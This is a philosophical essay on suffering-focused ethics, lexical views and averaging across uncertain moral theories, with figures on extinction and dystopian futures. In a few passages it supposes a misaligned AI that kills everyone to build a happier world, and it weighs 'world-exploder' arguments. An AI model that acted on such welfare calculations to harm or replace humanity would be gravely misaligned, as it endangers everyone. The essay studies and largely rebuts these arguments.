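A lexical view needs a threshold, but a pain just above it may feel almost the same as one just below it. Even so, the view implies that no number of the milder pains would be as bad as one of the more severe. A less drastic view lets the weight rise with intensity. If mild suffering has a weight of 1 and extreme suffering a weight of 10, an Indifferent World with 450 units of mild suffering and 50 of extreme suffering is worth 1,000 − 450 − 500 = 50. Moving ten more units from mild to extreme makes it worth −40. This view avoids a sudden jump to infinite weight, but it still implies that enough faint contentment can outweigh torture.

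Strict negative utilitarianism extends the priority to all suffering, however mild. No finite weight *w* on suffering gives the same results in every case, because a world could always have more than *w* units of happiness for each unit of suffering.

Knutsson (2017), in a draft of *The world destruction argument* (2019), defends the strict view by denying that any experience is ever above neutral. When he examines his own experiences, including the moments people usually call the peaks of life, he finds mostly relief, sometimes with excitement about what comes next, and nothing he would call positive. *H* is then zero for every world, so the size of *w* doesn't matter. Knutsson admits that other people describe their experiences differently. He puts much of this down to how people choose to label experiences, and isn't sure what more anyone can say. Someone who is confident that she enjoyed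 a piece of music, and wasn't merely relieved by it, has little reason to give up that belief just because Knutsson doesn't share it.

Prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, gives extra weight to bad lives rather than bad feelings. It adjusts the welfare of each whole life using a curve that flattens as welfare rises, then adds up the results. For example, on the curve *f*(*x*) = 1 − *e*⁻ˣ, a life at +2 counts for about 0.86 and a life at −1 counts for about −1.72. If the Indifferent World consists of a thousand lives at +0.5, it is worth about 393. If it consists of five hundred lives at +2 and five hundred at −1, it is worth about −427. Total welfare is 500 in both versions, but the first is better than an empty universe, which is worth 0, and the second is worse.

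The procreation asymmetry doesn't fit the formula either. The formula gives every world a number, so any two worlds can be compared, but the asymmetry makes a happy world and an empty one incomparable. Someone who accepts the asymmetry can't say that the Indifferent World is better than nothing, and may not be able to say that it is worse.

### An argument that some suffering is beyond compensation

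Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows how to reach a lexical view from premises that many people would accept before seeing where they lead. He compares whole lives. A "tortured" life is extremely bad, and a "lousy" life is almost, but not quite, worth living. The argument has two main premises:

- Some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lousy lives.
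- However many good lives we add to a world, we could make the overall change one for the worse by also adding enough lousy lives.

Mogensen also assumes that we can compare any two populations, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people whom a choice doesn't affect make no difference to which option is better. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that one tortured life were no worse than some number of lousy lives, say a million. Two tortured lives would then be no worse than two million lousy ones, and ten billion would be no worse than ten thousand trillion. That contradicts the first premise, so a single tortured life is worse than any number of lousy lives.
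2. Take any world, and add as many wonderful lives as you like. By the second premise, we can also add enough lousy lives to make the whole change one for the worse.
3. Replace all the lousy lives with one tortured life. By step 1, the result is worse still.
4. So adding one tortured life along with any number of wonderful lives is worse than adding nobody.

If the baseline is an empty universe, any future that contains even one tortured life is worse than nothing. A single tool in lifelong agony would make the Indifferent World worse than an empty universe, even if everyone else in it flourished.

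This conclusion is surprisingly hard to avoid, though Mogensen doesn't claim that we should accept it. Of the three background assumptions, he finds comparability the most plausible to drop, but the other two still imply that some number of tortured lives can't be compensated for. If that number is ten billion, and we expect 10²⁸ people in the future, which is one estimate of the future population, each person's chance of a tortured life would have to be below one in a billion billion to keep the expected number of such lives below ten billion.

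A totalist will reject the first premise. If a tortured life has a value of −1,000 and a lousy one −0.001, then more than ten thousand trillion lousy lives are worse than ten billion tortured ones. Philosophers call this the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, and many find it as hard to believe as the original, though some don't see what is repugnant about it. Someone might instead say that neither group is worse than the other. Mogensen shows that, in that case, the instant death of all sentient life would still not be worse than a future with enough tortured lives in it, however blissful the other lives are.

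The remaining option is to reject the second premise, as the version of the total view with higher and lower pleasures does. Mogensen points out that this would help an optimist about the present world if its vast numbers of small animals have slightly bad lives. But it would also allow a single ruler's life in the Indifferent World, if good enough, to make up for any number of slightly miserable tools, which is the kind of trade-off that makes people dislike such a world.

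Accepting the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion seems the least objectionable of these options for anyone who already adds up welfare across people. Very large numbers of slightly bad lives are hard to imagine, so the feeling that they could never add up to something dreadful may be unreliable. This argument will not persuade anyone who doubts that suffering in different people adds up.

Some people think Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas" supports the conclusion more directly. In the story, the happiness of a city depends on keeping one child in a cellar, starving and covered in sores. Most citizens come to terms with this, but a few leave and never return. Vinding argues that if the story troubles us, our own world should trouble us much more, since around 200 million people rate their lives in the worst category on surveys.

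Mogensen doesn't think the story shows that the child's suffering outweighs the city's happiness. Walking away does nothing for the child, so it makes more sense as a refusal to take part in a wrong. He suggests changing the case so that the child lives in a distant country and nobody in the city benefits from her misery, but rescuing her would somehow destroy the city. In this version, he loses the sense that the city's happiness is too little to justify letting her suffer. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld considered a similar case and said he still had that reaction. The original story closely resembles the Indifferent World, where the tools suffer because they are useful, so part of our horror at that world may also be a reaction to how its rulers treat the tools. The same amounts of happiness and suffering might seem less bad if an earthquake had caused the suffering.

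### The world-exploder and the pinprick

If a single tortured life makes any future worse than nothing, and such lives are almost certain to occur, then it would be better if nobody else ever came into existence. Mogensen considers this the greatest drawback of the lexical view. R. N. Smart made a similar objection to strict negative utilitarianism in 1958, asking whether a "benevolent world-exploder" would not be "truly the saviour of mankind". Ingemar Hedenius had raised the same problem for his own theory three years earlier.

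The objection is strongest when the world is nearly perfect. A paradise might contain a million units of happiness and, because someone pricks a finger, a thousandth of a unit of suffering. Strict negative utilitarianism ranks this paradise below an empty universe and implies that anyone who could end it instantly and painlessly should do so. Very few people can believe that. But the paradise's break-even weight is a billion, so someone who counts suffering 10 or 1,000 times as heavily as happiness would keep it. So would someone who gives lexical priority only to extreme suffering. The pinprick is therefore a serious problem for the strict view, but it doesn't affect most other suffering-focused views.

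Knutsson replies that total utilitarianism, the usual alternative to negative utilitarianism, is no better. He takes both as theories on which the right act is the one with the best result, and considers two cases in which someone can painlessly kill everyone and replace them with other beings. The victims live on an Earth like ours in one case and in a paradise without any suffering in the other. Total utilitarianism implies that the killing is right in either case if the new beings would have even slightly more total welfare. Dale Jamieson described this problem in 1984, but philosophers have mostly ignored it and kept repeating Smart's.

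The running example includes such a case. Suppose that a misaligned AI could kill everyone, causing 8 units of suffering, and then build the Indifferent World. On the total view, the result is worth 500 − 8 = 492, compared with 40 if it leaves the Prolonged Present alone. If those are its only options, total utilitarianism implies that it should kill everyone. Strict negative utilitarianism implies that it shouldn't, because suffering would rise from 20 units to 508.

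Torbjörn Tännsjö, a utilitarian, has written warmly about wiser and happier beings one day replacing us, and imagines a starry sky in which every light is a blissful robot. Knutsson notes that Tännsjö may have a slow and peaceful replacement in mind, and adds that killing to prevent something worse seems less objectionable than killing to create more happiness. We accept that a vet may put down an animal in agony and that the police may shoot someone about to commit a massacre, but it is hard to think of a case where we would accept killing someone to make room for a happier person.

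This comparison seems fair, and it shows that a consequentialist can't reject negative utilitarianism because of the world-exploder and then adopt total utilitarianism without further argument. But it doesn't make the world-exploder any more acceptable, and someone who thinks killing everyone would be wrong in both cases has a reason to reject both theories of right action. The pinprick case is also still an objection to the strict ranking, because even someone who would never kill anyone may find it incredible that a paradise is worse than nothing.

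Vinding tries to make that ranking easier to believe. He used to be a total utilitarian who thought an empty universe would be a tragedy. He reasoned that death is bad because it means less sentient life than there would otherwise have been, and that failing to create a happy person must be bad for the same reason. He now thinks that death is bad because of the suffering and frustrated wishes it involves. He points out that sentience also stops every night when we fall asleep, and hardly anyone minds. An uncreated person has no wishes or projects to frustrate, so the badness of death gives no reason to regret an empty universe.

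That answers one argument for filling the universe, but a totalist can offer another that doesn't involve death. She may think that joy is good and that a universe with some joy is better than one with none. Vinding asks what it means for this joy to "outweigh" someone's suffering, and complains that people who rely on the idea rarely defend it. Within one life, we can at least ask the person whether the pain was worth it. In the Indifferent World, the joy and the suffering may belong to different tools, and the ones that suffer get nothing in return. But any view on which a great many broken legs are worse than one broken back also has to add up harms across people, even though nobody feels the total. Suffering-focused views that allow such comparisons need a similar defense.

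### Why suffering-focused writers reject violence

Even if a world is worse than an empty universe, it doesn't follow that anyone may destroy it. That would take an extra premise, such as that we should always bring about the best available outcome, and Mogensen stresses that his argument doesn't include one. We may also have strong reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on how much welfare the future contains.

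Even people who think that only results matter have practical reasons against violence, several of which Knutsson lists. Some concern what might replace us: more wild animals, aliens who cause more suffering than we would, or an AI that creates vast numbers of new minds. Even if Earth were left lifeless, sentient life could evolve again.

A failed attempt would also cause suffering and prevent none. Suppose a strict negative utilitarian believes, rather optimistically, that everyone's death would cause 8 units of suffering and prevent the Prolonged Present's 20. A failed attempt would still cause the 8 units, so trying would reduce expected suffering only if the chance of success were above 40%. Nobody could be that confident about something so difficult and uncertain.

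Knutsson also thinks that both kinds of utilitarian have strong tactical reasons to compromise with people who disagree with them. Almost everyone wants the world to go on, so someone who openly wanted to end it would lose all chance of working with others on shared goals, such as better treatment of farmed animals. He mentions a stranger argument too, based on the idea that people who reason alike tend to act alike. A very large universe may contain many others in similar positions but with different values. If I decide to override everyone else's wishes, I should expect more of them to do so too, and some of them will do things I think are terrible.

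Reasons like these depend on the facts. If much more suffering were at stake, the required chance of success in the example would fall, and a person who refrained from violence only because of that calculation would have to reconsider. This is why it matters that many suffering-focused writers also accept rights or duties that don't depend on a calculation. Someone who believes that people have a right not to be killed can hold an extremely bleak view of the future, and work to make it less bad, without needing a calculation to rule out violence.

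Another approach is to change what the theory minimizes. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, proposes a negative utilitarianism based on needs, including the needs to avoid suffering and to keep one's autonomy. Killing people against their will would frustrate their need for autonomy even if it ended all their pain. When helping some people would frustrate the needs of others, the theory gives no verdict without a fuller ethical analysis. This blocks the simple argument that reducing suffering calls for killing everyone, but it leaves open what the fuller analysis would conclude about people in unbearable pain whose relief would reduce other people's freedom.

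## Judging when the outcome and the right moral view are uncertain

On the total view, the Indifferent World is better than an empty universe and the Malign World is worse. Someone who has to choose before knowing which of them will come about needs to know how likely each one is. If the Indifferent World has probability *p* and the Malign World is the only alternative, the gamble is worth

500*p* − 1,900(1 − *p*)

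This is above zero only if *p* is above 1,900/2,400, or about 79%. A totalist who is 75% sure that future rulers will be indifferent, and thinks they will otherwise be malign, should prefer a future with no one in it, because the gamble is worth −100.

A chance of the Mindless World doesn't affect whether the gamble is better or worse than emptiness, since that world is worth zero. The gamble is better if the Indifferent World is more than 3.8 times as likely as the Malign World. With a 90% chance of the Mindless World, 8% of the Indifferent World and 2% of the Malign World, the total is 40 − 38 = 2, so the gamble is slightly better than emptiness.

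Extra weight on suffering lowers the value of both populated worlds and so raises the threshold. With a suffering weight of *w*, *p* must be above

(2,000*w* − 100) / (1,500*w* + 900)

| Suffering weight | Indifferent World | Malign World | Probability the Indifferent World needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | −1,900 | 79% |
| 1.2 | 400 | −2,300 | 85% |
| 1.5 | 250 | −2,900 | 92% |
| 1.9 | 50 | −3,700 | 98.7% |
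| 2 | 0 | −3,900 | No probability is enough |

At a weight of 2, the Indifferent World is only as good as an empty universe, so the gamble would be no better than emptiness even if the Indifferent World were certain. Just below that weight, the judge would have to estimate the chance of the Malign World more precisely than any forecast of the distant future allows. Raising the weight from 1.5 to 1.9 cuts the tolerable chance of the Malign World from about 8% to 1.3%.

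All these thresholds use the empty universe as the baseline. On the total view, the gamble beats the Prolonged Present only if *p* is above 81%. But if human extinction had an even chance of leaving the Malign World behind, extinction would be worth −950, and the gamble would beat extinction at any *p* above 40%. Someone who puts *p* at 60% should then rank the empty universe first, the gamble second and extinction last. When extinction is the baseline, there is also a threshold for weights above 2, which is about 53% for a weight of 2.5.

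### What preventing extinction would lead to

In *S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures*, OscarD (2024) describes how the range of possible futures affects what someone should work on. If very bad futures have a significant probability, making them less likely or less bad is very valuable, whatever the odds of extinction. If bad futures are very unlikely but good ones vary enormously in value, it may be best to aim for the astronomically good ones. Preventing extinction matters most when both extremes are nearly impossible and the realistic outcomes are early extinction or a moderately good future.

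In the running example, suppose that extinction would leave no one, and that survival would have an 80% chance of leading to the Indifferent World and a 20% chance of leading to the Malign World. Survival is then worth 20 on average, so cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point adds 0.2. Moving one percentage point of probability from the Malign World to emptiness adds 19, or 95 times as much.

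OscarD plots the possible futures on a nearly logarithmic axis that allows negative values. The Indifferent World is 6.9 units to the right of zero and the Malign World is 8.2 units to the left. They look almost equally far from zero, but the Malign World is 3.8 times as bad as the Indifferent World is good, so looking at such a graph is a bad way to judge an expected value.

The calculation for extinction also assumes that lowering its probability raises the probability of each other future in proportion to how likely that future already was. Vasco Grilo, replying to OscarD, thinks the probability would mostly go to futures only slightly better than early extinction. He argues that if a pen disappears from your desk while you are away for ten minutes, it is far more likely to be in your home than on Mars. OscarD still thinks a spread over all the other futures is the natural assumption.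 The answer probably depends on the danger, since a civilization that deflects an asteroid can go on as before, while one that barely survives a war may stay close to extinction for a long time.

### Two moral views without a common unit

Uncertainty about morality raises a different problem. Suppose someone thinks the total view and a view with a suffering weight of 4 are each 50% likely to be right. The Indifferent World is worth 500 on the total view and −1,000 on the suffering-focused one. The average is −250, which seems to make it worse than an empty universe.

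But this average assumes that a unit of happiness matters equally on both views and that they differ only about suffering. Suffering might instead matter equally on both, with happiness mattering only a quarter as much on the suffering-focused view. A future's value on that view would then be *H*/4 − *S*, so the Indifferent World would be worth −250 and the average would rise to +125. Because dividing all of one view's values by 4 is a positive affine transformation, it doesn't change how that view ranks futures and gambles, but it does change the average from negative to positive.

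An average therefore needs a shared unit. A common way to get one is to choose two outcomes and assume that the difference between them matters equally on every view. Moorhouse and MacAskill test this method on three utilitarian views, giving each a credence of one third. On the first view, value has no limits. On the second it has a ceiling and a floor, and on the third it has only a ceiling, at the same height as the second's. Moorhouse and MacAskill first set extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 on every view.

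| Future | No limits | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

They then compare two options. The safety-focused option has a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia (their word for a near-best future) and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The scores below are calculated from their figures, taking eutopia as the best feasible future and dystopia as the worst.

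| Option | No limits | Ceiling and floor | Ceiling only | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Upside-focused | 0.6 | 0.6 | −999.3 | −333 |

The safety-focused option scores much higher, and almost all of the difference comes from the ceiling-only view, under which a 10% chance of the worst future lowers the score by 1,000 units.

If the difference between the worst feasible future and extinction instead matters equally on every view, all the ceiling-only values must shrink by a factor of 10,000 so that the worst future scores −1 on that view too. The safety-focused option then averages 0.27 and the upside-focused option 0.37, so the choice reverses. The facts about the options and their ranking on each view are unchanged. The safety-focused option is still better on two of the three views, which together have two-thirds of the credence.

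The two units lead to opposite answers whenever, on the ceiling-only view, the worst feasible future is more than about three times as bad as the best one is good. The result therefore doesn't depend on the invented figure of −10,000.

The baseline also matters when averaging across moral views. Moving one view's zero doesn't change the gap between the two options. But when extinction marks one end of the unit, replacing it with another outcome stretches some views' scales more than others, which changes how much each view influences the average. The outcome chosen for the other end of the unit also affects that influence.

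| Difference assumed equal on every view | Safety-focused | Upside-focused | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best feasible future | 0.53 | −333 | Safety-focused |
| Worst feasible future to extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 | Upside-focused |
| Worst to best feasible future | 0.14 | 0.17 | Upside-focused |
| Extinction to common-sense utopia | 168 | 1,584 | Upside-focused |

### Should the size of the universe affect the unit?

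Moorhouse and MacAskill reject defining the unit of value by the best or worst feasible future, because those futures depend on how large the universe is. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realize that the part of the universe we could affect is over a billion times larger than people had thought. If value has no upper limit, the best feasible future is then also over a billion times better than people had thought. If that future must still score 1, anything of fixed size, such as a happy century on Earth, falls to less than a billionth of its old score. If value has a low upper limit, the happy century keeps roughly its old score.

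So if someone divided her credence between these views and then learned that the universe was larger than she had thought, she would have to give the unlimited view almost no weight when choosing between two policies for the Earth. That seems absurd, as Moorhouse and MacAskill say, since a larger universe is hardly evidence against the view that value has no limits.

Defining the unit as the difference in value between extinction and the common-sense utopia avoids this objection, because the size of that utopia is known. But it gives the unlimited view enormous influence over any choice that involves other star systems. The best feasible future would be worth 10,000 units on that view and only 1.25 on the other two, so even a 1% credence in unlimited value would settle most choices between good futures.

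Variance normalization, which Moorhouse and MacAskill find more plausible, uses the whole range of possible outcomes instead of two chosen ones. It takes a fixed probability distribution over futures and sets each moral view's unit of value to one standard deviation, which measures how widely that view's values for those futures spread. In general, then, no view has higher stakes than any other. Under their own assumptions about the distribution, Moorhouse and MacAskill find the two options almost equal, with the safety-focused one slightly ahead.

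The method is sensitive to those assumptions. The upside-focused option wins if each of the four futures in the table has a probability of 25%, but the safety-focused option wins if the worst future has a probability of 1% and the others have 33% each. When dystopia is rare in the distribution, values on the ceiling-only view are less spread out, so that view's unit is smaller and a 10% risk of dystopia counts for more. It is odd that someone who believes dystopia is rare in general should fear the same 10% risk more, though a defender can answer that 10% is a more exceptional danger in a world where dystopias hardly ever happen.

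### Comparing the views two at a time

Moorhouse and MacAskill also describe a method based on what the views have in common. Bad things add up without limit on both the unlimited view and the ceiling-only view, and the two agree about every choice between purely bad outcomes. If we keep lowering the ceiling, the ceiling-only view approaches strict negative utilitarianism, which plausibly agrees with ordinary utilitarianism about how bad suffering is. So we can assume the worst feasible future is equally bad on both views.

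We can then compare the ceiling-only view with the ceiling-and-floor view. They agree about all choices between good futures, so we can assume that the distance from zero to the ceiling matters equally on both. Together, the two comparisons put all three views on one scale.

In the example, the worst feasible future must also be worth −10,000 on the unlimited view, so we multiply all the values on that view by 10,000. The best feasible future is now worth 10,000 on that view and 1 on the others. By the same arithmetic as before, the safety-focused option averages about 167 and the upside-focused option about 1,667, so the upside-focused option is much better by this measure.

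The least secure step is the claim that negative and ordinary utilitarians agree about how bad suffering is. Negative utilitarians may think that ordinary ones overrate happiness, but they may just as easily think that ordinary ones underrate suffering, as in the case with a suffering weight of 4. If suffering were more than about 5.5 times as bad on the ceiling-only view as on the unlimited one, the safety-focused option would again be the better choice.

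Moorhouse and MacAskill avoid strong conclusions about comparisons between moral views, but they suggest that, on the most plausible methods, the difference between zero and the best feasible future is greatest on the view that value has no limits. That view would then have the most influence on choices between futures that are all better than extinction, and most good futures would again score far below the best one. But plausible methods disagree about which option to choose, especially when an option risks something worse than extinction.

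### A ceiling without a floor

The ceiling-only view has some appeal for anyone who would refuse to gamble away the common-sense utopia, but Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that it may lead people to favor extinction. On their figures, if survival leads to either the best or the worst feasible future, a chance of roughly 1 in 10,000 of the worst makes extinction as good as survival. Very few people could be confident that the chance is lower than that.

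The problem remains even with only a little credence in the ceiling-only view, if one unit of value is the difference between extinction and the best feasible future. With 1% credence in that view and the rest in the other two, the worst future has an average value of about −101, compared with 0 for extinction and 1 for the best future. A chance of about 1 in 102 of the worst future is then enough to make extinction preferable.

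This argument is about extinction that leaves no morally valuable successor. If a hostile AI replaced us, the worst feasible future could still happen, so the ceiling-only view doesn't automatically favor human extinction.

### Why average at all?

Some philosophers think these difficulties show that the whole method is mistaken. A moral view doesn't specify how its unit compares with a rival view's. If both ways of averaging the total view with the suffering-focused one are consistent with everything either view implies, there may be no fact about which is right.

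The claim that different moral views' units can't be compared seems too strong if it covers every pair of views. Two totalists who disagree only about whether beetles can suffer surely agree about how much a human headache matters, so their units can be compared. The claim is much more plausible for views that differ in structure, such as a total view and one that ranks futures by whether they contain justice.

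Other views, such as those that accept the procreation asymmetry, can't be averaged because they don't assign numbers. Lexical views break the axiom of continuity because they hold that mild pleasures can't make up for even the smallest risk of torture. Considering only views that satisfy the axioms is reasonable for Moorhouse and MacAskill's purpose, but it excludes several of the views that most often lead people to say a future would be worse than nothing.

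The simplest alternative is to act on the view one finds most likely to be true and ignore the others, a rule philosophers call My Favorite Theory. It needs no common unit and works for views that don't assign numbers. It also lets people act on what they believe instead of on a compromise that nobody believes.

But the rule can be reckless. Suppose a woman gives 51% of her credence to the total view and 49% to the view with a suffering weight of 4. She must choose between an empty universe and a gamble with an 80% chance of the Indifferent World and a 20% chance of the Malign World. The gamble is worth 20 on the total view, so she accepts it if she follows her favorite theory. On the suffering-focused view, it is worth −2,380 if a unit of happiness counts the same on both views, or −595 if a unit of suffering does. If she averages the two views, she refuses the gamble in either case. She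 would accept it only if a unit of happiness mattered less than a hundredth as much on the suffering-focused view as on the total view.

A defender of My Favorite Theory can reply that calling this reckless assumes some comparison between the views, which is what is in dispute. That is a fair reply to any exact figure, but it is less convincing when every comparison that seems at all reasonable gives the same answer.

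The rule's result also depends on how the judge counts theories. In the example with the two options, she might give 34% of her credence to unlimited value and 33% to each of the two views with a ceiling. Her favorite theory is the unlimited one, so she takes the upside-focused option. If she instead counts the two views with a ceiling as versions of one theory, that theory has 66% and she takes the safety-focused option, even though her credence in each view is the same as before.

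### What the 2025 debate added on downside risk

In March 2025 the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, held a week-long debate. Members voted on whether the next person or sum of money would do more good by reducing the chance of human extinction or by increasing the value of futures in which we survive. In *Announcing*, which set out the rules, Tremlett (2025) counted futures worth less than zero on the "value of the future" side, so anyone who mainly feared such a future had to vote against giving priority to preventing extinction.

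"Our" meant intelligent life that originated on Earth, so it would not count as extinction if conscious AI systems killed everyone and went on to live good lives. Some voters overlooked or disliked this definition, and one said he had ignored it. So two people who cast the same vote may have been using different extinction baselines.

Ryan Greenblatt replied to the announcement with a ranking that uses several baselines. He put an enlightened human society at the top, followed by human control about as democratic as today's and then by a human dictator. Next came human extinction that spared other primates, because those primates might develop their own civilization in 10 to 100 million years. Below that he put a lifeless Earth, then a takeover by misaligned AI, then a lifeless Earth in a universe without aliens, and finally various s-risks.

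Several voters in Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025) were unsure whether the future would be good or bad, and concluded that it was safer to try to improve it. A simple calculation supports their conclusion. If extinction has a value of zero, the total expected value is *P* × *K*, where *P* is the probability of survival and *K* is the expected value of the future if we survive. Raising *K* by a small amount always increases this total, even if *K* is negative, but raising *P* increases it only if *K* is positive.

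Tremlett himself drew the opposite conclusion from doubt about morality. He suspected that if he had lived a century ago, he would have found nothing wrong with visions of the future that would look bad to him today, and he thought most moral frameworks at least recommend preventing extinction. Another commenter, niplav, thought many moral views give much more importance to avoiding bad outcomes than to producing good ones, but still considered extinction the easier problem to work on and valued the chance for later people to decide what is best.

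In the algebra, we assume that we can tell an improvement from a mistake, and Tremlett is right that people often can't. But his worry applies mostly to plans for an ideal society. Preventing the Malign World would be an improvement according to the total view, every suffering-focused view and almost any other view that anyone holds.

Joseph Chu was more pessimistic. He was sentimentally inclined to expect a good future, but thought it more rational to treat a future of positive value, extinction and a future of negative value as equally likely. He argued that suffering tends to outweigh equal happiness, so we should put more effort into preventing the bad futures. In the running example, equal odds give an expected value of about −467. But equal odds are hard to justify. If he had listed four kinds of good future and one kind of bad one, giving each kind equal odds would have made good futures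 four times as likely as bad ones.

Mikhail Samin found negative futures very implausible, arguing that it almost never makes sense to spend resources on harming another agent who is smart enough to make it unprofitable. That is a decent reason not to expect threats between powerful agents, but it doesn't apply to beings who can't retaliate, such as hens or sentient tools. Mogensen thinks that our treatment of animals may be a bad sign for artificial minds that we come to see mainly as tools.

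Dylan Richardson disagreed that digital servants would be as likely to suffer as to flourish. He argued that farmed animals and slaves are badly suited to what their owners want from them, whereas an ideal digital servant would be glad to be useful. He still thought that suffering minds were at least half as likely as generally happy ones. If that ratio were right and these minds filled worlds like the Malign and Indifferent Worlds respectively, the chance of the happy outcome would be far below the 79% that a totalist needs to take the gamble.

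The philosopher Tyler John described the same worry more personally in Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025). He tends not to prioritize s-risks, because he expects our descendants to spend very little of their energy on anything that causes suffering, whether intentionally or not. But he suspects that nearly all value lies in the extremes, and maximizing pleasure doesn't appeal to him much, while maximizing suffering sounds awful. His intuitions resemble the ceiling-only view, on which even a very small share of energy might determine whether the future was worth having.

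Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, was almost 100% confident that creating a new being has no benefit for its own sake. OscarD asked how anyone could be so sure about a subject as difficult as population ethics. St Jules answered that he doesn't believe in moral facts that are independent of what people value, and was predicting which values he would keep after careful reflection. His uncertainty is therefore about his own future judgment, and he expects to keep the asymmetry because it is among his strongest intuitions.

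MacAskill made a similar challenge to John, who had guessed that a surviving civilization would achieve about a millionth of all possible value. MacAskill said that such a low figure is hard to maintain once one allows for moral uncertainty. John agreed that he should be humbler, and gave 1 in 30 odds that people who share his general outlook would largely converge on what matters. He estimated that if one in twenty influential people came to share that outlook, about 1/600 of the resources would go to something he values. That is over 1,600 times his original estimate, and nearly all of it depends on a convergence he considers unlikely.

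MacAskill also said he has no theory of value he is happy with. He finds it problematic to give up a common-sense utopia for a 10% chance of one twenty times as large and a 90% chance of extinction, although the gamble has twice the expected value if value has no limits. But he thinks views on which additional value counts for less and less are really problematic too.
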